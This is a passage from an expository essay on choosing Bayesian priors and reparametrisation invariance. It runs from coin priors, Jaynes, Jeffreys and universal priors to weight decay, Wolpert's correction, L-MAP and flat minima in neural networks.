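| Odds of tails | $1/p^2$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.5 |

The last three priors are *improper*: their total over all coins is infinite, so they are not probability distributions. Statisticians use such priors anyway when the data make the posterior total finite. For the prior flat in the odds of heads, that takes at least two tails. After three heads and one tail, the posterior is proportional to $p^3/(1-p)$, whose total is infinite because it grows too fast near $p = 1$. With a prior flat in the odds of tails, the same data give a finite total and an estimate of 0.5.

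Hutter notes that Haldane's prior, which is flat in log-odds, and its many-coloured analogue are the only priors of their kind that treat the alternatives symmetrically and also stay the same after merging or splitting colours. This is attractive, but Haldane's prior has a serious drawback. If a coin has landed heads on every toss so far, even just one, it predicts heads on the next toss with certainty.

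### Symmetries of the problem

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that indifference had failed because people applied it to the wrong things. For consistency, *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) requires anyone who knows exactly as much about one problem as about another to use the same prior for both. So if a transformation turns a problem into another about which we know exactly as much, it must leave the prior unchanged. With enough such transformations, only one prior may be left.

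These transformations change the coins themselves, whereas a relabelling changes only their names. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every coin, for example, replaces each coin with a different one. Any prior describes the same beliefs after a relabelling if it is converted properly. Requiring a prior to stay the same when the coins are transformed restricts the choice of prior, and it rests on the judgement that our information about the coins is the same before and after.

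Jaynes's showpiece was a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s. If a chord of a circle is drawn at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle? The chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. If the distance from the centre to the midpoint is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If the two ends fall uniformly on the circumference, it is 1/3. If the midpoint falls uniformly over the disc, it is 1/4, because the inner disc has a quarter of the area.

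Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pictures somebody tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so its answer, if it has one, cannot depend on them. Because size cannot matter, the straws that also cross a smaller concentric circle should form the same pattern on it as on the large one. The distance $r$ from the centre to a chord's midpoint must then have a density proportional to $r^{q-1}$ for some positive $q$, which rules out uniform end points and makes the chance of a long chord $(1/2)^q$. If the circle is shifted slightly sideways, the straws that cross both the old and new circles must give matching probabilities on each. This happens only if $q = 1$, so the answer is 1/2.

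Jaynes also predicted the distribution of chord lengths that tossed straws should produce. If the straws produced any other distribution, they would have to produce different distributions on different circles, which a person too clumsy to aim at a circle could not arrange. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. The chord lengths of the 128 straws that crossed it agreed closely with the prediction.

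Critics accept Jaynes's mathematics but dispute how much it settles. According to the 2015 R-bloggers post *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups*, the physicist Alon Drory (2015) argued that the requirement about the circle's position concerns how the straws fall, not who is watching, and so builds in one way of throwing. Drory's alternative is to impale each straw on a dart and throw the darts. Shackel similarly argues, on logical grounds, that Jaynes answered only a restricted version of Bertrand's question. The straw experiment does not resolve this dispute because it tested only one way of throwing.

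The method works cleanly for positive quantities with an arbitrary unit, such as lengths. If switching from inches to centimetres should not matter, the prior must be flat in the logarithm of the quantity. Van Fraassen applies this to the cubes. Given an edge between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is under 2 cm is $\log 2/\log 3$, or 0.631. Given a face area between 1 and 9 cm², the probability that it is under 4 cm² is $\log 4/\log 9$, also 0.631, because squaring a length doubles its logarithm and so leaves the ratio unchanged.

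The success does not extend to a mixture of water and wine, each making up between 10% and 90% of a glass. The probability that at least half is water is 0.267 under a prior flat in the logarithm of water's share, but 0.5 under one flat in the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water. The share is $1/(1+\text{ratio})$. Taking logarithms turns the division into a change of sign, which keeps a flat prior flat, but the addition of 1 still distorts it. A coin's $p$ and its odds are also a share and a ratio. Van Fraassen reports that Jaynes conceded the ambiguity in this case.

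For the coin, Jaynes chose the transformation that multiplies every coin's odds by the same constant. This singles out the prior that is flat in log-odds, which gives a prediction of 0.75. Anyone who doubts that the transformation leaves the information unchanged has no reason to accept the prior. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter in the online edition of Jaynes's posthumous textbook, later still called the translation of information into priors the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

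### The Jeffreys prior

Hutter tests whether rules for choosing priors are invariant under reparametrisation. A rule passes if applying it to a new parameter gives the same prior as applying it to the old parameter and converting the result. The rule "use a flat prior" fails this test. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a rule that passes and doesn't require the problem to have any symmetry.

The rule uses the Fisher information. If $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of data $x$ under the model labelled $\theta$, then

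$$I(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\log f(x\mid\theta)\right)^{2}\right],$$

where the average runs over data that the model $\theta$ itself generates. If a small change in $\theta$ makes typical data much more or less probable, the information is large. With several parameters, $I$ becomes a matrix with one row and one column for each. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of $I(\theta)$, or of the determinant of the matrix.

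The proof of invariance takes one application of the chain rule. In a new parameter $\phi$, the derivative inside the bracket is the old derivative multiplied by $d\theta/d\phi$. That factor does not depend on the data, so it comes out of the average squared:

$$I(\phi) \;=\; I(\theta)\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right)^{2}, \qquad \sqrt{I(\phi)} \;=\; \sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right| .$$

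The last factor is the Jacobian factor, so applying the rule in $\phi$ gives the converted prior. With several parameters, the matrix is multiplied by a Jacobian matrix on each side, so its determinant is multiplied by the square of the Jacobian determinant. Taking the square root leaves the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which is the factor needed.

For one toss of a coin, the derivative of the log-probability is $1/p$ if the coin lands heads and $-1/(1-p)$ if it lands tails. Averaging the squares gives

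$$I(p) \;=\; p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{p(1-p)} ,$$

so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. After three heads and a tail the posterior is a Beta(3.5, 1.5) distribution, and the predicted chance of heads is 3.5/5, or 0.70, between the 0.667 and 0.75 of the flat priors.

In 1922 Fisher used the angle $\theta$ defined by $\sin\theta = 2p-1$ to argue against flat priors. The coin's Fisher information is constant in this angle, so a prior flat in $\theta$ is the Jeffreys prior, though Fisher did not recommend it. Equal steps in $\theta$ separate coins that are equally hard to tell apart by tossing, and the Jeffreys prior gives these steps equal probability.

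### A prior that depends on the experiment

The Fisher information averages over data that might have come up, and which data might have come up depends on how the experiment was to end. Suppose the four tosses came out heads, heads, heads, tails. If the plan was to toss four times, the prediction is 0.70. Suppose instead that the plan was to toss until the first tail. The expected number of tosses is then $1/(1-p)$, and the information grows in proportion:

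$$I(p) \;=\; \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{p(1-p)} \;=\; \frac{1}{p(1-p)^2} .$$

The Jeffreys prior becomes $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1}$, the posterior is Beta(3.5, 1), and the predicted chance of heads is 3.5/4.5, or 0.778. The two cases differ only in the tosser's intention, since the coin, the tosses and the likelihood $p^3(1-p)$ are the same.

The Jeffreys prior's dependence on the experiment is a serious fault to the many statisticians who accept the likelihood principle, by which data bear on a parameter only through the likelihood. The prior can be defended as expressing ignorance relative to an experiment, but then it no longer describes what anyone knows about the coin. This defence also gives no guidance to someone who combines a fixed run of tosses with a run that stopped at the first tail, because the final posterior depends on which experiment's Jeffreys prior they start from.

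### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed a different rationale in 1979: choose the prior under which the experiment is expected to teach the most. The amount taught is the mutual information between model and data,

$$\int \pi(\theta)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x\mid\theta)\,\big\|\,m(x)\big)\, d\theta , \qquad m(x) = \int \pi(\theta)\, f(x\mid\theta)\, d\theta ,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the penalty for predicting the data with the mixture $m$ when the true model is $\theta$. The integral is another average over models, so it has the same value in every parametrisation.

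Bernardo's *reference prior* maximises this quantity in the limit of infinitely many repetitions of the experiment. In that limit it often coincides with the Jeffreys prior. Hutter gives a reason in terms of prediction. After $n$ observations, the total extra penalty paid by a Bayesian who does not know the true model $\theta_0$, out of $d$ parameters, is about

$$\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta_0)} + \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12 \log\det I(\theta_0) ,$$

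where the $\pi$ in the middle term is the number 3.14. If the prior is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I}$, the first and last terms add up to a constant, so the penalty is the same whichever model is true. Any other prior does better for some models and worse for others, and its worst case is worse.

Bernardo's rationale shares some of the Jeffreys prior's difficulties. Hutter lists improper priors, dependence on the model class, and answers that can change depending on which parameters are treated as nuisances and which as being of interest.

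The limit of infinitely many observations matters too. For a single coin toss, the prior that maximises the mutual information puts probability 1/2 on a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 on a coin that always lands tails. One toss then identifies the coin and gives one bit of information, the most a two-way outcome can give. This prior does not depend on the parametrisation, but it assigns probability zero to getting three heads and a tail in four tosses.

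### Twenty-six decay rates

For coins, the choice of prior changes the prediction by a few hundredths. After 300 heads and 100 tails, the priors that gave 0.667, 0.70 and 0.75 all predict heads with a probability between 0.748 and 0.750. *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022) shows that the choice can matter much more when a model has many parameters.

Their main example is a radioactive source that contains several elements with different half-lives. With $d$ elements in equal proportions, the mean count rate at time $t$ is

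$$y_t \;=\; \frac1d\sum_{\mu=1}^{d} e^{-k_\mu t} ,$$

and the unknown parameters are the decay rates $k_\mu$. Abbott and Machta simulated observations at 26 times between $t = 1$ and $t = 5$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and fitted models with 1 to 26 rates to the same data. With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit, and so did two alternatives. With 26 rates, the Jeffreys prior pulled the average predicted curve more than 20 standard deviations away from the best-fitting one.

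The cause is the way the Jeffreys prior weights models, not overfitting, since the additional rates hardly affect the curve. The Fisher information defines a distance between models, measured in standard deviations of the data. Models closer than about one unit are practically indistinguishable. Typical scientific model families extend many units in a few directions and much less than one unit in all the others. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to volume, which multiplies the lengths in all directions, including those too short for the data to resolve.

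Suppose a model has one long direction and 25 short ones, and that every short direction is 0.01 units wide in one half of the model and 0.02 in the other. No experiment of this size could detect the difference in width. Yet the second half has $2^{25}$ times the volume, so the Jeffreys prior gives it about 34 million times the probability.

Abbott and Machta work out a case of this kind, a cone with a long axis and $d-1$ thin directions that widen steadily along it. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the position along the axis raised to the power $d-1$. If a measurement puts the model at position $x$, the posterior is centred about $(d-1)/x$ standard deviations further towards the thick end. With 26 parameters and $x = 10$, the shift is more than two standard deviations. In the decay model the short directions vary much more, and a shift of 20 standard deviations means that the prior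 overrides a likelihood ratio of about $e^{200}$.

Their alternative also maximises mutual information, but for the amount of data the experiment will actually collect rather than in the limit of infinite data. The resulting prior usually consists of separate points, roughly one standard deviation apart. It does not spread probability along directions too short for the data to resolve, because doing so would add no information. Beyond three decay rates, the expected information under this prior barely changes as $d$ grows, whereas under the Jeffreys prior it is less than one bit with 26 rates. The Jeffreys prior, supposedly one of ignorance, therefore amounts to near certainty about the curve. In a sample of a million models from it, all the predicted curves fell in one small region.

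Like the Jeffreys prior, this prior is the same in every parametrisation, but unlike the Jeffreys prior, it depends on the amount of data. Running an experiment $M$ times multiplies the Fisher information matrix by $M$, and the resulting constant factor cancels when the Jeffreys prior is normalised. The alternative prior changes with $M$ and approaches the Jeffreys prior, away from the model's edges, only as $M$ becomes enormous. Abbott and Machta note that scientific models commonly have directions $10^{-10}$ times as important as the main one. Resolving those would take $10^{20}$ repetitions.

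Their comparison favours their own prior in one respect. When they tested many observations, using 11 rates, they drew the observations from the distribution that their prior predicts. Every prior does well on average for models drawn from it, and the Jeffreys prior would have done well on models drawn from the small region where it puts most of its weight. The size of the Jeffreys prior's failure still counts against it, since few people who claim ignorance about decay rates mean to exclude nearly every curve.

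The new prior is hard to compute, and earlier numerical work had stopped at two parameters. It also depends on how much data the analyst expects. If far more data arrive than expected, the prior's points are too far apart. A log-normal prior on the rates, a common but unprincipled choice, beat the Jeffreys prior in high dimensions but also got worse as $d$ grew. Abbott and Machta found the same concentration in models of enzyme reactions with three and eight rate constants. They mention neural networks, climate models and complicated biological reactions as cases where nobody knows which details are safe to ignore.

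### Priors from the length of a program

Hutter defends a prior that avoids densities altogether. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting hypotheses by simplicity, and Kolmogorov complexity makes simplicity precise. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of a hypothesis $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. The *universal prior* gives the hypothesis the weight

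$$w_\nu \;=\; 2^{-K(\nu)} .$$

Each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. The weights of all hypotheses sum to at most one, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another.

For a coin, the universal prior gives positive probability to every value of $p$ that a program can compute, such as 1/2 or 1/6, and none to the rest. This fixes a problem with all densities, which give every single value of $p$ probability zero. Under a flat prior, for example, the hypothesis that a coin *always* lands heads has probability zero, and no run of heads can raise it. Hutter shows that if half of the prior probability sits on that hypothesis and the other half is flat, its probability after ten heads is 11/12.

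The universal prior attaches probabilities to single hypotheses, so relabelling them involves no Jacobian factor, but it can change the length of the shortest program for each. The coin with $p = 3/4$ has odds of 3 and log-odds of $\log 3$, and adding conversion instructions to a program that prints one of these labels gives a program that prints another. If the conversion takes $k$ bits in either direction, complexities change by about $k$ bits at most, and weights by a factor of about $2^k$ at most. Hutter claims invariance in this sense, up to a constant factor and for simple relabellings. The same argument covers merging the colours of the urn.

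Complexity depends on the choice of universal computer, and switching to another can add a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A ten-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. The definition also allows strange machines. For any universal computer and any favourite coin, say $p = 0.9$, we can build a new computer that prints that coin when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest as before. The new machine is also universal, and on it the coin has a weight of 1/2.

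Hutter acknowledges the problem and says that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, and four tosses is a short sequence. The proposed remedy is to include all of our scientific background knowledge with the tosses, so that the string is long enough for reasonable machines to agree approximately. Nobody can do this exactly, because no program computes $K$. The universal prior has strong guarantees over long runs of data, but for the coin it replaces an arbitrary choice of parameter with an arbitrary choice of programming language.

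### Priors as beliefs

Subjective Bayesians do not think a rule is needed to choose a prior, because they take a prior to record what a particular person believes. They treat a belief about coins as a belief about sets of coins. A person can say how likely it is that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and do the same for other ranges. The answers define a measure, which the change-of-variables rule can express in any parameter. Believing that the factory's edge lengths are evenly spread therefore implies believing that half the cubes have volumes under 1 cubic centimetre, so no conflict arises.

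A drawback of the subjective view is that two people with the same information may reasonably hold different priors. Jaynes thought this intolerable in science and wrote that personal probability, as the American statistician Leonard Savage understood it, belonged to psychology. Hutter tries to reconcile the subjective and objective views by starting with an objective prior, conditioning it on everything a person has experienced, and using the result as that person's subjective prior. This only helps someone who has already settled on the objective prior. The subjective view also offers little help to someone with no opinion about 26 decay rates, who will in practice use a convenient default.

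### How many rules are invariant?

Many priors for a coin still pass Hutter's test. If we multiply the Jeffreys prior by any positive quantity that depends on the coin's distribution but not on how we parametrise it, the new rule also passes, because $\sqrt{I}$ still supplies the Jacobian factor.

One such quantity is the variance of a single toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, which is $p(1-p)$. Raise it to a power $c$ of your choice. The prior is then proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{c-1/2}$, and after three heads and a tail the predicted chance of heads is

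$$\frac{3.5 + c}{5 + 2c} .$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives the Jeffreys prior and a prediction of 0.70. Setting $c = 1/2$ gives the prior flat in $p$ and a prediction of 0.667, and $c = -1/2$ gives the prior flat in log-odds and 0.75. Varying $c$ gives every prediction strictly between 0.5 and 1, each from a rule that all parametrisations agree on. The flat prior also comes from such a rule if the rule is to be flat in the chance of heads, whatever parameter is used for the computation. Invariance excludes only the rule of being flat in whichever parameter is in use.

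Choosing $c$ requires an outside reason. A physical mechanism like Bayes's table, where a randomly landing point sets the chance of success, supports $c = 1/2$. Wanting to treat equally distinguishable coins equally, for a fixed number of tosses, supports $c = 0$. Someone who has handled ordinary coins and expects this one to be close to fair might choose $c = 50$, which puts roughly two thirds of the prior probability between 0.45 and 0.55. They would then put the chance of another head at 0.51.

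## What does a penalty on the weights assume?

People who train neural networks seldom choose a prior as deliberately as someone who sets $c = 50$ for a coin. They add a penalty on large weights to the loss, usually because it improves predictions on new data. But minimising the penalised loss amounts to finding a MAP estimate, with the penalty acting as a prior on the weights. The function this selects therefore depends on the choice of parametrisation.

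### Weight decay is a Gaussian prior

Suppose that a network with weights $w$ gives the output $f_w(x)$ for the input $x$, and that each observed answer $y_i$ equals the output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log p(w \mid \text{data}) \;=\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \text{constant}.$$

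Multiplying everything by $2\sigma^2$ does not move the minimum, so the MAP weights minimise

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2 , \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} .$$

This is squared error with weight decay, and *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) derives it in the same way. Qiu and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is also a negative log-likelihood, and that a penalty on the absolute values of the weights corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

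A strong penalty thus means a prior that is narrow relative to the noise. Many training programs average the squared error over the $n$ examples instead of summing it, so their penalty coefficient corresponds to $\lambda/n$. Keeping that coefficient fixed while collecting ten times as much data makes the implied prior variance ten times smaller. People usually pick the coefficient by trying several values on held-out data, so $s$ seldom reflects what anyone believed beforehand.

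Relabelling a model can change its penalised estimate. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ that is itself the prediction, one measurement equal to 1, and $\sigma^2 = s^2 = 1$. The penalised loss is $(w-1)^2 + w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0.5$. If we instead label the model by $v = 1/w$, an example from Qiu and colleagues, the density per unit of $v$ gains the Jacobian factor $w^2$. (This label leaves out $w = 0$, which has probability zero.) The loss becomes $(w-1)^2 + w^2 - 4\log|w|$, which is lowest at $w = 1.28$. The same prior now keeps the weight away from zero, and the estimate is larger than the only measurement. The posterior mean of $w$ is 0.5 in both cases.

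Qiu and colleagues did this with a curve built from many bumps and fitted to noisy points. The MAP estimate tended towards small bump heights in the original weights and towards non-zero heights in the inverted weights, where the fitted curve was less smooth.

Engineers who relabel a network rarely convert the prior, though. They put the same penalty on the new weights, which in the small example means minimising $(w-1)^2 + v^2$ and gives $w = 1.38$. This penalty assumes a different prior, under which $1/w$ is Gaussian, so the posterior average changes too. The move from 0.5 to 1.28 comes from maximising a density, while the move to 1.38 also involves a change of prior.

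### Wolpert's correction term

Hardly anyone cares about a network's weights except for the function they produce. Wolpert therefore proposed looking for the most probable function. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and exactly as many weights as outputs to specify. Let $J(w)$ be the absolute value of the determinant of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. By the change-of-variables rule, the density over functions is the density over weights divided by $J(w)$ (apart from a constant that counts equivalent weight settings). The most probable function therefore minimises

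$$-\log p(w \mid \text{data}) + \log J(w) ,$$

which is the ordinary penalised loss plus a correction term.

Wolpert's example is a network with a single output, $\tanh(w \cdot x)$, and inputs that consist of a single one and otherwise zeros. The $i$-th input then gives the output $\tanh(w_i)$, so each weight controls one output. The derivative of $\tanh(w_i)$ is $1/\cosh^2(w_i)$, and therefore

$$\log J(w) \;=\; -2\sum_i \log\cosh(w_i) .$$

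This term is lower for larger weights, so it pushes them away from zero, opposing weight decay. If the noise variance is 1/2, so that squared error has coefficient 1 in the loss, and there is one observation for the weight, then without weight decay the corrected loss has no minimum and the weight grows without bound.

With a penalty $\alpha w^2$ there is a minimum. Take $\alpha = 0.6$ and an observed output of 0.5. The corrected loss for this weight is

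$$(\tanh w - 0.5)^2 + 0.6\,w^2 - 2\log\cosh w .$$

| Procedure | Weight | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 0.307 | 0.298 |
| Weight decay with the correction | 1.253 | 0.849 |
| Bayesian model average | – | 0.266 |

Here the most probable function approximates the average much less well than the most probable weight does. Tanh squeezes all large weights into narrow ranges of outputs near 1 and −1, so the density over outputs can be high there even when the probability is small. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no data, the corrected loss is lowest near $w = \pm 5$, where the outputs are about ±0.9999, yet the prior puts less than 6% of its probability on outputs beyond ±0.995.

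The remedy still depends on a choice of label, because the density over functions is a density per unit of *output*, and outputs can be labelled in different ways too. If we record the same output by its inverse tanh, which is the weight itself, then $J$ is 1 and the correction disappears. The same issue arises for a classifier, whose outputs can be recorded as probabilities or as log-odds.

As with the coin, one can justify ordinary weight decay by including the correction in the prior, but this changes the Bayesian average. Under the new prior, the Gaussian multiplied by $1/\cosh^2 w$, the most probable output is 0.298, and the average falls from 0.266 to 0.172 because the new prior gives less probability to large weights.

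Wolpert saw the correction as useful because it favours simple networks. $J$ is small wherever large changes in the weights barely alter the function, so a rough description of the weights is enough to specify the function. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function. Wolpert thought the correction justified some common practices, such as removing hidden neurons or forcing several of them to share weights.

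At such points, however, $J$ is exactly zero and the density over functions is infinite, so the peak no longer depends on the data. Wolpert concluded that the prior must fall to zero there, but slowly enough to keep some preference for simple networks, at a rate the analyst chooses.

### The most probable function of a modern network

Most networks do not have exactly as many weights as outputs to specify, and then the matrix of derivatives is not square. Qiu and colleagues extended a form of Wolpert's term that avoids this problem. Let $J_w(x)$ now stand for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at input $x$ with respect to the weights. They maximise

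$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \log p(w) - \tfrac12 \log\det \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_X}\!\big[J_w(x)^\top J_w(x)\big] ,$$

where the average runs over inputs drawn from a distribution $p_X$. The determinant measures how much the function changes, over those inputs, when the weights move a little.

The prior and the data don't determine $p_X$, so somebody has to choose it. Consider the one-weight model $f(x) = w^x$ with two possible inputs, 1 and 2, which give outputs $w$ and $w^2$. Suppose we measure the output at input 1 and get 1, again with $\sigma^2 = s^2 = 1$. If $p_X$ contains only input 1, the derivative is 1, there is no correction, and the answer is $w = 0.5$. If both inputs count equally, the averaged squared derivative is $\tfrac12(1 + 4w^2)$, and the answer is $w = 0.18$. If only input 2 counts, the averaged squared derivative is $4w^2$, which vanishes at $w = 0$. The density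 is infinite there, so the answer is 0 whatever we measured.

As $w$ varies, the pair of outputs traces a parabola, and the density is per unit of length along this curve. Changing how much each input counts stretches some parts of the curve more than others. If the outputs were linear in the weights, the curve would be a straight line and this change would not matter. Qiu and colleagues describe $p_X$ as fixing the geometry of function space, meaning what counts as a small difference between two functions. Using inputs like those the network will receive is reasonable, but weight decay did not require this assumption.

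Their method did well when its assumptions were right. In a synthetic problem with 200 sine and cosine waves, they gave the model the true prior and noise level and matched $p_X$ to the test inputs. The most probable function then had lower test error than the most probable weights and was less prone to fitting noise. The method performed best only with the right $p_X$, and when they set the model's noise level to ten times the true value, the determinant term outweighed the data and the fit was poor.

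The infinite density at $w = 0$ also has a general cause. At input 2 alone, $w$ and $-w$ give the same output, and $w = 0$ is the point this symmetry leaves unchanged. Qiu and colleagues prove that the determinant is zero at any weight setting that such a symmetry leaves unchanged. In a network with two hidden neurons, swapping them is such a symmetry, and it leaves the weights unchanged if the neurons are identical. Slightly raising an incoming weight of one neuron and lowering the matching weight of the other by the same amount then leaves the output unchanged to first order. Almost every network has interchangeable neurons, and therefore has points where the density over functions is infinite. Strictly speaking, these points are the best solutions by that density for any data set.

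(Positive scaling in ReLU networks makes the determinant zero everywhere. That does less harm, because one can drop the zero factors throughout and use the product of the others.)

To remove the infinities, they add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the diagonal of the matrix before taking the determinant. This is still too expensive for a large network, so they let $\epsilon$ be large compared with the matrix's eigenvalues, which turns the logarithm of the determinant into a simple sum. The result is L-MAP, which is ordinary weight decay plus the penalty

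$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon\beta^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_X} \big\| f_w(x) - f_{w+\psi}(x) \big\|^2 , \qquad \psi \sim \mathcal N(0, \beta^2 I) .$$

L-MAP adds a little random noise to the weights and penalises the network if its outputs change. The noise is the same size for every weight, whichever parametrisation is used. L-MAP is therefore not reparametrisation invariant, although invariance was one of the attractions of the objective it approximates.

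L-MAP had lower test error than weight decay alone on seven of eight regression data sets from the UCI collection, a public archive of mostly small problems. Four of these gains were smaller than one standard error. The clearest gain was on a data set about naval engines, where the error fell from 0.032 to 0.018.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, L-MAP was 95.5% accurate, against 95.4% for weight decay. Its calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 1.4%, against 2.5% for weight decay. Calibration improved only when $p_X$ consisted of photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with other classes. The calibration error was 2.6% when $p_X$ was the training photographs and 3.0% when it was random noise. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, none of the three choices of $p_X$ improved calibration.

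### Peaks and averages

The most probable function is closer to the Bayesian average than the function at the most probable weights in some problems but not in others. Qiu and colleagues varied the width of the prior in their regression with bumps of height $e^\theta$. The most probable function was closer when the prior's standard deviation was 10 or 20, but the function at the most probable weights was closer when the standard deviation was 1.2.

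A peak can mislead for reasons unrelated to labels. MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, imagines measuring a property of four widgets and getting 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. The prior for each widget is a Gaussian around zero whose spread is unknown, anywhere between 0.1 and 10. Averaging over the spread and then maximising the posterior density gives estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4. Adding four unmeasured widgets to the list shrinks the estimates for the measured ones to about ±0.04, with error bars of only 0.11.

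The collapse happens because a narrower Gaussian has a higher peak. Narrowing the spread from 2.8 to 0.1 makes the prior density at its centre 28 times higher for each widget, which is a factor of about 600,000 for four widgets and nearly 400 billion for eight. Setting all the estimates close to zero lowers the likelihood by a factor of about 70 million, so the gain exceeds the loss with eight widgets but not with four. Almost none of the probability is near the resulting peak, and the true Bayesian predictions for the measured widgets do not change. MacKay points out that large networks resemble the eight-widget case, because they contain many weights that the data hardly determine. His own method, the evidence procedure, gives 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5 in both cases.

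### Does anyone relabel a network in practice?

Qiu and colleagues end by doubting how much this matters. Nobody reparametrises a model in the middle of training, and engineers have refined their architectures and training methods together with the standard parametrisations. A penalty that works in the standard parametrisation may therefore need no justification in others.

The doubt seems right about one use of weight decay. If an engineer tunes the penalty on held-out data for one architecture in one parametrisation, the penalty is a way to get good test results, and it doesn't matter how it would behave under a different parametrisation.

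Engineers change the parametrisation between projects. Weight normalisation, a popular technique, writes a neuron's weight vector as a length times a direction, $w = s\,v/\|v\|$. Multiplying $v$ by a positive constant leaves $w$ unchanged, so $v$ can shrink towards zero without altering the function. A penalty on $v$ therefore doesn't favour some functions over others, while a penalty on $s$ does.

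The choice of parametrisation also matters when people compare models by marginal likelihood. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and used a Laplace approximation to estimate its log marginal likelihood as −212.7. They then rewrote the same network with weight normalisation, repeated the calculation without converting anything, and got −227.1. A gap of 14 would normally be enough to choose between two models, but here it came entirely from the parametrisation, since the fit to the data contributed −143.4 both times.

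Lack of invariance does undermine the interpretation of weight decay as a belief. The claim that small weights are more probable implies something about functions only once we specify the parametrisation.

### Flat minima as a parallel case

Many researchers think that a network generalises better to new data if it sits in a flat minimum, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights move away. The usual measures of flatness come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. One is its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is closely related to the determinant term of the previous pages, because the Hessian of squared error is approximately the average of $J_w^\top J_w$ over the training inputs when a network fits its training data well. Qiu and colleagues found that both of their function-space methods led to flatter minima.

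Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that such measures can change while the function stays the same. Take the two-weight network $w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$ with positive weights and a single training example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The loss and its Hessian at a perfect fit are

$$L = \tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 , \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

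The trace is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. At (1, 1) it is 2, and at (10, 0.1) it is 100.01, although both settings compute the same function and so generalise equally well.

Dinh and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region has the opposite problem. Unless a whole layer is zero, that volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat.

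These examples rely on weight symmetry. Dinh and colleagues gave a separate argument about reparametrisation. If we record $w_2$ in tenths, as $v_2 = 10 w_2$, the second derivative for that weight becomes 100 times smaller. A non-linear relabelling can make one minimum flatter and another sharper at the same time.

*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) points out that the first argument fails under weight decay, because the penalty changes when the weights are rescaled. In the toy network the penalty is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is also the trace, so weight decay selects the flattest of the equivalent settings. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the only minimum with positive weights is at about (0.995, 0.995), and (10, 0.1) is no longer a minimum.

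Shoham and colleagues replace the trace with a "soft rank", $\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves more than the penalty does. In the toy network with $\lambda = 0.01$, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), whereas the trace differs fifty-fold between these points. They also show that if a network is calibrated and its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs, the expected gap between loss on new data and training loss, multiplied by the number of training examples, approaches the soft rank. This result does not cover networks that are very confident in their mistakes.

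### Writing down the metric

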